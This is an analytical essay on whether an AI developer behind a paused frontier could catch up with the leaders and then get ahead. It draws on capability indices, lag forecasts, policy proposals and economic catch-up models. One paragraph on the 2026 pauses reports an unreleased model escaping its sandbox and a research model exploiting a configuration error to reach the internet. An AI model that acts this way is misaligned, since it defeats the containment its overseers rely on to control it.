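# Catching up with a paused AI frontier and advancing beyond it

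## What it means to catch up with a stopped leader and to go past it

The most capable AI models come from a few American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai build models that reach the same level some months later. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, estimates that this lag has averaged seven months since 2023. If the American companies stopped improving their models today, when would a follower seven months behind catch up, and when would it be a year's progress ahead?

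A follower catching up with the stopped leaders knows that their level is achievable and can learn from their models and publications. Once it passes them, it has nobody to learn from. Anyone who assumes the same speed for both stages is assuming that the second is no harder than the first, which may be true but needs an argument.

People ask this question because some are now seriously proposing to slow AI development. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposed outside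 evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination between governments. Amodei also said that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He concedes that American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, a limit that *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) describes.

How much that limit matters depends on what a follower would do after catching up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if the fear is that China would advance the frontier far on its own.

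### Terms

The *frontier* is the highest level of AI capability that anyone has reached by a given date, and the *public frontier* counts only released models. A *leader* is a developer or country at the frontier, and a *follower* is one below it. A frontier is *stopped* when its leaders have stopped raising it, even if their existing models stay in use. The follower reaches *parity* when it reaches the level where the leader stopped. *Overtaking* means going past that level. A forecast of overtaking needs a margin as well as a date, because without one it could mean passing the old record by one point or by a year's progress.

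*Guidance* is everything a follower gains from having someone ahead, including proof that a thing can be done, hints about the method, tested techniques, cheaper data and the outputs of the leader's models. Research towards a level someone has already reached is *guided*, and research towards a level nobody has reached is *unguided*. A follower's *own pace* is the speed at which it would advance without guidance. Nobody can observe this speed while a leader is ahead, because every measurement of the follower's progress includes the effect of any guidance it had.

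### How developers build a model, and what a follower can copy

A large language model begins with *pretraining*, in which it acquires its basic abilities by learning to predict text from an enormous dataset. This is the most expensive and time-consuming stage, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). In the next stage, *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Before the final run, researchers put a good deal of effort into experiments, because each new idea for a model's architecture takes a series of trials to test. All of this work, including the failed experiments, uses *compute*, the computing power needed to train, test and run models. A follower who knows which ideas worked can skip many of the failed experiments.

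*Distillation* is a more direct way to learn from a leader. The follower sends questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) would also count using the stronger model only to judge the weaker one's answers. Anthropic has repeatedly reported tracing distillation to Chinese companies and, as quoted by the software developer Willison, has called for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations". How much these operations have contributed to Chinese models is unknown. Distillation requires a stronger model that the follower can query, and it helps less as the follower approaches that model's level.

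As techniques improve, it also takes less compute to match a level of capability that someone has already reached. Researchers call this *catch-up algorithmic progress*. It can bring a follower with modest resources to a level that once took the largest computers in the world. There is no record of falling compute requirements for a level that nobody has reached yet.

### One scale for many models

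The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score for a model's general capability, which it estimates from several dozen benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. The method is item response theory, familiar from the design of school examinations, where a candidate's chance of answering correctly depends on the candidate's ability and the difficulty of the question. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D*, the capability at which a model would score 50%, and a slope *a*, which expresses how sharply scores rise around that point. For a model of capability *C*, the predicted score is

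score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A statistical fit then finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a*, for all the models and benchmarks at once, that bring the predicted scores closest to the observed ones. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a *C* of 140 would score 12%, one at 150 would score 50% and one at 160 would score 88%. Two models can receive values of *C* that can be compared even if they haven't taken the same tests, as long as other models' results link those tests.

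The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. It compares a gap of 8 points to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

A follower can match the leader in one field well before it does so overall, and a single overall score doesn't show this difference. The analyst scaling01 judges Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, comparable to current American models at coding. Yet on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. The scores are also imprecise. scaling01 computed a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for Kimi K3, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2, a range equal to nearly four months of progress at the frontier.

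### The two lags

The *backward-looking lag* is the time since the leader first had the follower's current capability. If a follower scores 152 in December and the leader first scored 152 in May, the lag is seven months. The *forward-looking lag* is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability. If the leader is at 160 and the follower, at 152, gains 8 points a year, the lag is twelve months. The backward-looking lag can be measured from past results, with some error, while the forward-looking lag has to be forecast. The two are equal only if the follower gets from its current capability to the leader's as quickly as the leader did.

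In practice, the backward-looking and forward-looking lags can differ widely. scaling01 estimates Kimi K3's backward-looking lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months, because its score falls between those of two OpenAI models from early 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. For the forward-looking lag, the analyst took Anthropic's Mythos Preview, with an estimated ECI of 161, and projected that the Chinese trend would reach that score in March 2027, a lag of 11 months. That lag is counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Counted from the announcement of Kimi K3 on 16 July, it would be a little under eight months, so the choice of starting date accounts for about half of the difference between the two lags.

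Suppose the leaders stop at 160 with the follower at 152. A follower that gains 14 points a year, close to the 13.8 that scaling01 fits for Moonshot AI, reaches parity after seven months. If it kept that speed, it would reach 174, a year's progress ahead, in month 19. But part of that speed may come from guidance. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), a study for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast when both have equally capable models. If that rough ratio applies beyond parity, the follower's own pace is 7.4 points a year. It would still reach parity after seven months, but would not reach 174 until month 30, eleven months later than at its original speed.

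### What a stop can consist of

The sum also assumes that the leaders' level stays fixed and that the follower knows that level. Whether each assumption is true depends on what the leaders stop doing.

The leaders might stop releasing models but continue all their other work. The public frontier would then stay where it is while the real one advanced, and the follower would no longer know how far the leaders had gone. It could still query the models already on sale, but it could not distil the newer ones without access to them. Ideas may still reach it through publications, departing employees or theft.

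A halt to new training runs does more to hold the frontier in place, but researchers can still test ideas at small scale. Whatever they publish or leak still guides the follower, and the leaders would come out of the halt with improvements they had not yet tried at full scale. If research stopped too, the follower could draw only on published methods, models still in service and knowledge of what those models can do. Taking the models out of service would also end new distillation, although the follower could still train on answers it had already collected.

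A cap on compute slows the leader without stopping it, so the follower has to catch up with a frontier that is still advancing. Parrack defines pacing as running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by limiting the compute spent on it, while companies continue to deploy AI. The follower can still take guidance from the leader's work for as long as it remains behind. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei proposes a speed limit based on time instead, in which Congress would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor.

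Others would limit capability itself. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, gathered over 50,000 signatures for a moratorium on superintelligence, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November 2026, proposes thresholds that developers could pass only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. The thresholds would be based largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has begun publishing its progress on this measure, which gives followers a little guidance by showing them part of what the leader has achieved.

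Under any kind of stop, the leaders' best models are probably more capable than the public ones, because companies use models internally before releasing them. A follower could therefore pass every public model and still be behind. For example, Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public heard of it. The best released model on the ECI at that time was GPT-5.3-Codex, at about 155. If every American company had stopped that day, the best public model would have been about 6 points behind Mythos Preview, which scored 161. That gap is equal to about five months of progress. The estimate is rough, because the score of 161 has a 90% interval from 158 to 166, and scaling01 cautions that the February version may have differed from the one Anthropic later described.

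### The pauses of 2026

No leader has yet stopped in full, but OpenAI came closest with two pauses in 2026. In August it paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. This second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI writes of "a real competitive cost", but it used the second pause to repair its defences.

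Anthropic's delay was still in effect in early December. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend). Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company also adopted a 14-day wait before using any frontier-advancing model for research on more capable successors. Smaller-scale research continues, UA.News notes, and Anthropic may extend the delay if its security work falls short by January.

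Outsiders cannot check the original date, as the opinion blog Tech Trenches complains in *Same Song, New Ticker*. But the blog also notes that Anthropic disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October filing for a stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Some delay therefore probably occurred. Anthropic paused some general releases during this period but still released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count.

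The frontier therefore never stopped for a follower behind these companies. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and it may be for such close rivals. But at 14 points a year, six weeks of progress is 1.6 points on the ECI, less than half the width of the uncertainty around Kimi K3's score. Even if all the leaders had stopped together for six weeks, the effect on a follower seven months behind would have been hard to detect on the index.

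## How forecasts of overtaking are made

The pauses of 2026 were too short and too partial to show what followers do when their leaders stop. Forecasters have had to rely on what they can observe while everyone is still advancing, such as benchmark scores, the lag between countries and the supply of chips. Most of their forecasts give a date for when the follower will reach parity with the leader. A few give a date for overtaking, usually by any margin, and those that extend further assume that the follower continues at its earlier speed.

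### Crossing trendlines

One method is to draw a line through each country's best scores over time and see where the lines meet. scaling01 did this with two indices in the summer of 2026, shortly after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, and got opposite answers.

The first was the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted combination of benchmarks from the firm Artificial Analysis. Its scores can only run from 0 to 100, so the analyst fitted S-shaped curves instead of straight lines. The Chinese curve was about 2.9 months behind the American one and rising faster, so the two would cross in late 2027 if both trends continued. A note at the end of the analysis gives early 2027 instead, which is closer to the February date on which Moonshot's own curve passes Anthropic's. On the ECI, the Chinese trendline was 6.1 months behind, and the lines never cross.

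Much of the difference comes from what the indices measure. Short programming problems and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own, make up 58% of the weight of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 is strong at both. The ECI accounts for the difficulty of each benchmark, so scaling01 trusts it more as a measure of general capability. The forecast also depends on which companies are compared. Z.ai's ECI scores were rising by 16.2 points a year, OpenAI's by 14.3 and Anthropic's by 25. At those rates, Z.ai would eventually overtake OpenAI but not Anthropic. Leaving out one model, Mythos Preview, lowers Anthropic's rate to 18.1.

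Neither result is very informative about a stopped leader, since the American lines keep rising in both. The forward-looking lag is more relevant because it compares the follower's line with a fixed level. With Mythos Preview's estimated 161 as the target, the Chinese national trend gave the 11 months mentioned earlier, with a 90% range from 8.7 to 14.4. The lines for single companies gave 8.6 months for Moonshot and 8.8 for Z.ai, so both would reach parity in the last days of December 2026. Extending the same lines also gives dates for overtaking. A year's progress at the frontier is about 14 points, so a follower would be a year's progress ahead at 175, which Z.ai's line reaches in November 2027 and Moonshot's in December.

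The evidence for the second date is much weaker. scaling01 fitted the Chinese lines to models that Chinese companies built while American models were ahead, so the lines don't show how fast a company improves without a leader to follow. Chinese scores on the Artificial Analysis index have risen faster than American ones since about the autumn of 2025. scaling01 suggests first that catching up may be easier because the frontier shows the general direction for improvement. The analyst's other possible explanations are distillation, training aimed at highly visible benchmarks, luck, and the selection of the two fastest-growing Chinese companies for the comparison. To the extent that easier catch-up or distillation explains the faster rise, Chinese progress should slow at parity.

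The trend may already be bending. In November, Reuters reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times) that Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, had missed its planned release that month, and that Moonshot's Kimi K4 might not appear until around the middle of 2027. If Kimi K4 is the model that takes Moonshot to 161, it would arrive well after 22 February, the end of scaling01's 90% range for the company. One unnamed source partly blamed Z.ai's delay on better safeguards against distillation. A US rule that took effect on 19 November, restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, could lengthen the delay. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects blocked distillation to hurt first, because it affects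 the later training of intermediate releases. He expects lost compute to do more damage to the big pretraining runs behind flagship models. The reports rely on a few anonymous sources, and Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation. Even so, they are a reason to be cautious about extrapolating the trend, because its causes may be changing.

The same rule casts doubt on a forecast by Elon Musk, who predicted in June that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable, then the best American model available, in early 2027. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, replied that it "won't take that long", according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Both forecasts are about matching a fixed model, and neither gives a date for moving well past it.

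Other forecasters extrapolate the lag between models instead of their scores. A technology executive told NDTV that the gap between open and closed models had shrunk from ten months to four and would soon vanish. Similar forecasts of parity have failed before. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would match American capabilities that year, though it distinguished this from the American lead in total compute, which it described as more important. Well into 2026, the careers and research organisation 80,000 Hours still put the best Chinese models about six months behind.

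### The lag as a countdown

A simpler forecast treats the lag as the time left before the leader is overtaken. David Sacks, the former White House AI "czar", gave a well-known version in June 2026 while arguing against an AI regulator modeled on the Food and Drug Administration. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China," he said, as quoted in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. "So really, every month counts."

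How much a month counts depends on how far the leader slows. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead and cuts its speed to a fraction *s* of what it was, while the follower advances at the leader's old speed. The leader then loses 1 − *s* months of its lead every month, and the lead lasts for

*L* / (1 − *s*) months.

If the leader is seven months ahead and stops completely, *s* is zero and the follower catches up in seven months. If the leader slows by a fifth, *s* is 0.8 and catching up takes 35 months. A regulator that required approval before release would presumably slow companies rather than stop them, so each month of regulation would shorten their lead by much less than a month.

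Even if the leader stops completely, the seven-month countdown gives only the date of parity, and only if the follower covers the leader's last seven months of progress in seven months. Sacks's conclusion that the US could "lose this AI race" concerns what happens after parity. To reach that conclusion, his listeners have to assume, though nobody has said so, that the follower will keep progressing at the same rate once it has caught up, so that a twelve-month stop leaves it five months ahead.

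Sacks's own estimates of the American lead have not shrunk over time. In early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, he put the lead at three to six months, as Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race* reported. He gave the same figure at a conference later that year, again with a warning about regulation, according to Alper of Reuters. By June 2026 his estimate had grown to six to nine months. His warning was about what would happen if American companies slowed, and they kept moving throughout, so these estimates don't refute him, but nobody has yet seen the lead run out.

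### Forecasts from compute

Some forecasters use chip supplies to estimate how far apart the models should be. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the US had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%. This five-to-one ratio need not produce a large lag, because many American companies share the US total. In the group's scenario, China puts 10% of the world's compute into a single national project, the leading American project has 15 to 20%, and China stays three to six months behind through 2028. If the US keeps enforcing its chip controls poorly, its lead shrinks to almost nothing by 2030.

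So this, too, is a date for parity. The group says only that China will be in a strong position after that if AI's decisive acceleration doesn't come until the 2030s, when Chinese factories may be producing good chips in quantity. The forecast also has the leaders working the whole time. This matters because the group assumes that methods leak constantly in all directions, through published papers, conversations with rival models and researchers who change jobs. A follower could therefore keep picking up new ideas from a leader it had overtaken, but only if that leader was still working.

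In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander converts America's compute advantage into time. He estimates that a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years, and that the safety laws then under discussion might add 1 to 2% to the cost of training. A 2% increase would reduce the advantage from 10 times to about 9.8 times. If each tenfold increase in compute gives a lead of *T* months, the loss is *T* × log₁₀(10/9.8), or about 0.9% of *T*. For a lead of one to two years, that is about three to six days.

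The argument is convincing for rules of that size, which let a leader use 98% of its compute and delay it by a few days. Alexander doesn't extend the argument much further, and he accepts that stronger rules could matter in the 2030s if China has solved its chip shortage by then. The calculation doesn't cover a complete stop. A leader that puts no compute into new models will lose its lead to any follower that keeps improving, however many chips the leader owns.

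Anthropic's *2028* (2026) sets out two futures. In one, tighter chip controls and measures against distillation leave American models 12 to 24 months ahead, and China matches America's 2028 models in 2029 or 2030. The paper thus uses the same one to two years as both the backward-looking and the forward-looking lag. In the other, the controls stay loose. The introduction describes Chinese companies "catching up to the frontier and even overtaking America", but the scenario itself leaves them a few months behind, with slightly less capable models.

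Anthropic attributes the followers' near-parity to distillation, overseas compute, weak export enforcement and the use of American models as research tools, but these would not obviously take them further. Distillation becomes less useful as a follower catches up. Chips would still help after that, as would American models if they remained on sale, but Anthropic does not estimate how far they would take a company with nobody ahead of it. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since the measures it recommends would hold back its competitors.

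Whether the compute gap is narrowing or widening depends on what one measures. In 2018 the best Western chips were about ten times as powerful as the best Chinese ones, and the difference has since shrunk to about three times, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. If those trends continued, Chinese chips would eventually overtake Western ones. But a developer needs chips in large numbers, and Anthropic cites an estimate that the total computing power of Huawei's output will be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

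Any forecast that turns a compute gap into a fixed number of months also makes an assumption about speed. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculates that the leading American companies' sixteenfold compute advantage should by itself put Chinese companies about 13 months behind. The actual gap is smaller, which the institute attributes to distillation. A constant 13-month lag means that the follower moves along the leader's path at the leader's speed. If the leader stops, the same reasoning implies that the follower catches up after 13 months and then continues at the leader's old speed. This would require the follower's compute to keep growing as fast as the leader's did, and someone to keep finding better methods at the old rate with a sixteenth of the compute to test them on. The first condition might hold, depending on chip controls. The second is an assumption about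 research without a leader to follow, and the calculation provides no evidence for it.

### Forecasts of a slowdown

Two forecasts from late 2026 deal directly with American companies holding back. In December the newsletter ChinaTalk argued that, contrary to a common intuition, China probably wouldn't keep going at much the same rate and take the lead if the US slowed down, because Chinese companies advance partly by following American ones. They can distill American models, copy efficiency gains that American companies have already shown to work, and wait for expensive training data to become cheap.

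ChinaTalk considers two scenarios. In the first, the US restricts what companies put into research, for instance by capping compute or limiting the use of AI to automate research. This would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, because each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. If a sixteenfold compute advantage gives a 13-month lead, each halving shortens the lead by a little over three months, so an American company that gave up half its compute would keep most of its lead. In the second scenario, companies keep developing models but wait longer to release them. Suppose that Chinese companies gain six months of progress by learning from American models, and that American companies delay their releases by six months. The Chinese companies then lose about six months of newer models to learn from, and the gap between the two sides may hardly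 change.

Both conclusions assume that the leaders keep advancing, whether slowly or out of sight. When a frontier stops, a follower that makes any progress closes the gap. ChinaTalk's finding that the US could slow down and keep its lead therefore doesn't extend to a stop of any length. Its reasoning about the slipstream still applies, and suggests that the follower would advance more slowly once it took the lead.

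Avi Parrack's study for Forethought likewise concerns running research below full speed. Parrack argues that America's real advantage is its lead of several years in compute, since it leads in research by only a few months. The US could spend, say, twice as much compute on research as China, keep extending its lead, and use the rest of its compute for safety, security and deployment. Parrack also considers the objection that the US might accidentally lose its lead and China might pull ahead. The compute advantage makes this somewhat less worrying, because a leader that had only slowed down could speed up again. Even if the two sides ended up level, the US could still run about nine times as many AI systems. But the leader could speed up again only if it were free to do so. Under a binding stop, it could use its chips to deploy old models while the follower trained new ones.

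The newsletter writer mtslive, in *America First*, noticed a tension in the usual case against slowing down. Some people who warn that China will overtake the leader also say that it copies the leader, but a company that depends on the leader's models may be unable to take the lead when those models stop improving. The writer concedes that this is speculation, supported mainly by "a few interesting tweets". The two views are consistent if a follower needs guidance to catch up quickly but can manage without it later, though that would need some explanation.

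### The case for an undiminished pace

The strongest argument that a follower would keep its speed after catching up is that little of that speed came from the leader. Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that Chinese progress would not cease or slow substantially without access to American models. Beren accepts that distillation, or training on a frontier model's outputs, gives a new model an efficient start in reasoning, but calls it "far from being the primary driver" of Chinese progress. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* also describes distillation as only a partial explanation, and points to technical reports in which Chinese companies describe innovations that American AI leaders recognise as genuine. According to mtslive, American companies have adopted several of these techniques.

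Anthropic says that most gains in AI capability have historically come from using more compute. This is another reason to think a follower could overtake a paused frontier, though Anthropic may not have intended it as one. If Anthropic is right, a follower that can keep adding chips has a source of progress that doesn't depend on anyone being ahead, and it would still have that source after catching up.

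These arguments make it likely that a follower would keep advancing, but they are less persuasive about how fast. Beren's argument concerns distillation. A company that loses distillation while its rivals are ahead can still see what their products do, read what they publish and assume that the next level is possible. Once it had caught up, it would have none of these advantages in reaching the next level. The argument from compute depends on a growing supply of chips. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times. Paul Triolo, a consultant interviewed by VOA, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

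### Why the two tasks get merged

Part of the problem is that these forecasts measure the gap in months. "Seven months behind" counts months of the leader's past progress, but it sounds like the time the follower will take to catch up. 80,000 Hours explicitly treats the lag this way when it tells readers to expect whatever worries them about today's best American model from China about six months later. That may be a fair rule of thumb while the follower is behind. Beyond parity, there is no such past progress to count, because no leader has made those advances yet.

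The word "overtake" also causes confusion when it is used without a margin. State of AI, which publishes an annual report with predictions, forecast that a Chinese company would reach first place on a major leaderboard. As evidence it cited DeepSeek-R1's score of 79.8% on a mathematics competition, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, and concluded that with margins so thin, the outcome depended on release timing. That is right, but a company can take first place through release timing while doing little or no unguided research. Some headlines claim more than a brief lead. Wilkins (2026) is titled *China Is Starting to Pull Ahead of US in AI Race*, but it reported figures from Stanford's annual AI Index in which the best American model still led by 2.7% in March 2026. The AI Index did find that American and Chinese models had repeatedly traded places at the top since early 2025. Such brief swaps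 are possible only when the two sides are close, and we can't infer from them whether either could build a year's lead.

A trendline continues unchanged past parity, so forecasters can easily overlook that the follower no longer has the leader's work to guide it. A careful forecaster could add a bend at that point, but would have no past case of an AI leader stopping from which to estimate how sharp the bend should be. Leaving it out amounts to estimating that guidance is worth nothing, even though it looks like the neutral choice.

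Describing AI competition as a race makes the size of a lead seem unimportant, since the winner only needs to finish first. Lawfare objects that competition in AI has no finish line. But Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* attributes part of the Biden administration's policy towards China to a belief that the first country to achieve artificial general intelligence would gain irreversible dominance. On that view, a lead of one point at the right moment might be enough. But if the decisive level of capability is above the level where the leaders stopped, the follower still has to reach it without their example to guide it, so how fast it advances after catching up matters a great deal.

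The merged claim is also politically useful. Sacks used it against a federal regulator, and Lawfare quotes advertisements for a moratorium on state AI laws that warned "we can't let China get the upper hand". 80,000 Hours points out that Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad while he was in the White House, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who says China is "nanoseconds" behind, wants to sell it more chips. It also cites a *New York Times* finding that Sacks held stakes in 449 AI-related companies while shaping policy. Sacks says that ethics officials approved his arrangements. People who want AI to slow down are tempted instead to believe that a follower can't advance without its leader. This doesn't settle who is right, but it helps explain why a measured lag of some months is so often cited as evidence that the US would lose.

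### When merging does no harm

For some purposes only parity matters. In May 2026 Sacks warned that Chinese models could have advanced cyber capabilities within about six months, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*. A hospital or bank that has to repair its software before then needs to know when a second country will reach a level that the first has already reached, so it still needs the forward-looking lag. The six-month estimate may be wrong, but the repair plans don't depend on how fast Chinese companies would move afterwards.

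The follower's speed without a leader to follow also doesn't affect the forecast when the stop is short. If the leaders halt for six weeks and the follower is seven months behind, it won't reach parity before they resume. In a two-year stop, that speed matters much more. If the follower moves at the leaders' old speed throughout, it will be 17 months of progress ahead when the stop ends. If its pace halves at parity, it will be eight and a half months ahead.

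## What models of imitation and innovation imply when the leader stops

Whether a follower slows down at parity depends on how much of its earlier speed came from having someone ahead. Economists have studied this question for decades in countries rather than AI companies, to learn why some poor countries grow faster than rich ones and whether that growth can last. Their models separate what a follower takes from the leader from what it finds out for itself, so they can be used to work out what happens when the leader stops.

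### The advantage of being behind

Marx wrote that an industrial country shows a less developed one its own future. The economic historian Gerschenkron (1962), in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, broadly agreed, since Germany in the later nineteenth century had developed much as England had before it. A latecomer can borrow techniques that others have invented and tested, so it may industrialise faster than the pioneer did. Economists call this the advantage of backwardness.

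Gerschenkron also thought that latecomers needed institutions of their own. Aghion and Howitt explain in *Growth with Quality-Improving Innovations* (2004) that institutions which help a country catch up may stop helping it later. Their examples are Japan and Korea, which grew very fast from 1945 until the 1990s with large conglomerates, long-term ties between firms and banks, and subsidised loans.

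The advantage of being behind shrinks as less remains to be borrowed. In *Technology and Economic Development*, Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026) base their account of growth on the contrast between countries behind the frontier, which can adopt what already exists, and countries at the frontier, which usually have to invent. They presume that being behind does not help a country invent.

### Adoption without invention

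Nelson and Phelps (1966) put the idea into equations in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*. They were mainly interested in education, which they thought made people quicker to adopt new techniques. In their notation, *T* is the level technology would reach if every new technique came into use immediately, and it grows at a constant rate λ. *A* is the level actually in use, and *h* is the level of education.

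Their first model has a fixed delay:

*A*(*t*) = *T*(*t* − *w*(*h*))

The technology in use today is the best that was available *w* years ago, and *w* is shorter where people are better educated. This formalizes the countdown from the previous section. If *T* stops growing, the follower catches up after *w* years and then stops too, because it has nothing left to adopt.

Nelson and Phelps were not satisfied with this version, because the delay stays the same however profitable the unused techniques are. In their second model, the size of the gap matters:

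d*A*/d*t* = Φ(*h*) × (*T* − *A*)

Each year the follower closes a fraction Φ of the gap, which rises with education. If the gap starts out large, *A* grows faster than *T* and the gap narrows. As it narrows, *A*'s growth slows until both grow at λ. The gap then remains a constant proportion of *A*, equal to λ/Φ. If the frontier grows at 2% a year and Φ is 10%, the frontier stays 20% above the follower.

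If the frontier stops, λ is zero and the gap shrinks towards zero. In the example, it would halve about every seven years. The follower never quite catches up, and it can't pass the leader because it can't invent anything.

### A follower that does its own research

Real followers do invent things. Benhabib and Spiegel (1994), in *The role of human capital in economic development*, therefore gave each country a capacity for innovation as well as for adoption. They also replaced the abstract *T* with the level of the leading country, *A*ₗ. If *H* is a country's human capital, or roughly how educated its workforce is, the growth rate of its technology is

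(d*A*/d*t*)/*A* = *u*(*H*) + *c*(*H*) × (*A*ₗ − *A*)/*A*

The first term is the growth the country would achieve alone, which corresponds to a follower's own pace. The second is catch-up, which depends on the distance to the leader and on how well the country adopts foreign techniques. The leader has nobody to catch up with, so it grows only at its own *u*.

In this model, a follower with less human capital than the leader ends up growing at the leader's rate, some distance behind. A follower with more human capital overtakes the leader in finite time, because it innovates faster and also gains from catch-up until it draws level. A leader that stops has a *u* of zero, so any follower with some capacity for innovation will overtake it. Then the catch-up term disappears, and the new leader grows only as fast as it innovates.

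Benhabib and Spiegel tested the equation on 78 countries between 1965 and 1985, using education to measure both capacities. Among the 26 poorest countries, growth was clearly associated with catch-up, and there was no sign that domestic innovation contributed. Among the 26 richest, the pattern reversed, though the evidence for innovation was weak, significant only at the 10% level. These results mildly support the idea that guidance matters less near the frontier, since the study covered few countries and schooling was its only measure of the ability to innovate.

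### When imitation gives way to innovation

In the model of Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti (2006), in *Distance to Frontier, Selection, and Economic Growth*, the mix of imitation and innovation changes as a country approaches the frontier. Aghion and Howitt give a simple form of the equation:

*A*ₜ = *η* × *Ā*ₜ₋₁ + *γ* × *A*ₜ₋₁

Here *Ā* is the world frontier and *A* is the country's own level. The country gains something from last year's frontier by imitation, in proportion to *η*, and builds on its own knowledge, in proportion to *γ*. If *a* is the country's level as a share of the frontier, and the frontier grows at a rate *g*, dividing through by the frontier gives

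*a*ₜ = (*η* + *γ* × *a*ₜ₋₁) / (1 + *g*)

Nearly all the movement comes from *η* when *a* is close to zero, and *γ* matters more as *a* approaches one. The equation isn't meant for a country beyond the frontier, because it would imply that the country was imitating a leader it had already passed.

The model's main lesson is that imitation and innovation require different strategies. Established firms that invest heavily and keep their managers for a long time can be good at adopting known technology. Innovation depends more on choosing the right people and projects, and on dropping the wrong ones. In the working-paper version, Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti (2002) conclude that a society that can't switch from the imitation strategy to the innovation strategy never converges to the frontier. One reason it might fail is that those who profit from existing policies can bribe politicians to keep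 them.

Aghion and Howitt report some evidence for this. In data on more than 100 countries from 1960 to 2000, growth slowed more sharply as countries neared the frontier if they were less open, and also if starting a new firm there was expensive. In a separate study of 19 rich countries, higher education did more for growth the closer a country was to the frontier. These are correlations between national economies, and a handful of AI companies may behave differently. Still, they are a reason not to infer how well a follower could lead from how well it has followed.

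### Why a constant lag hides the follower's own pace

In all the models that include catch-up, a follower that grows more slowly than the leader falls behind until it has so much to borrow that it speeds up, while one that grows faster uses up what it can borrow and slows down. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson use this argument to explain why countries with very different abilities all end up growing at the frontier's rate, and why those abilities determine only how far behind they are. Aghion and Howitt find the same for any country that keeps innovating at a positive rate, "no matter how small".

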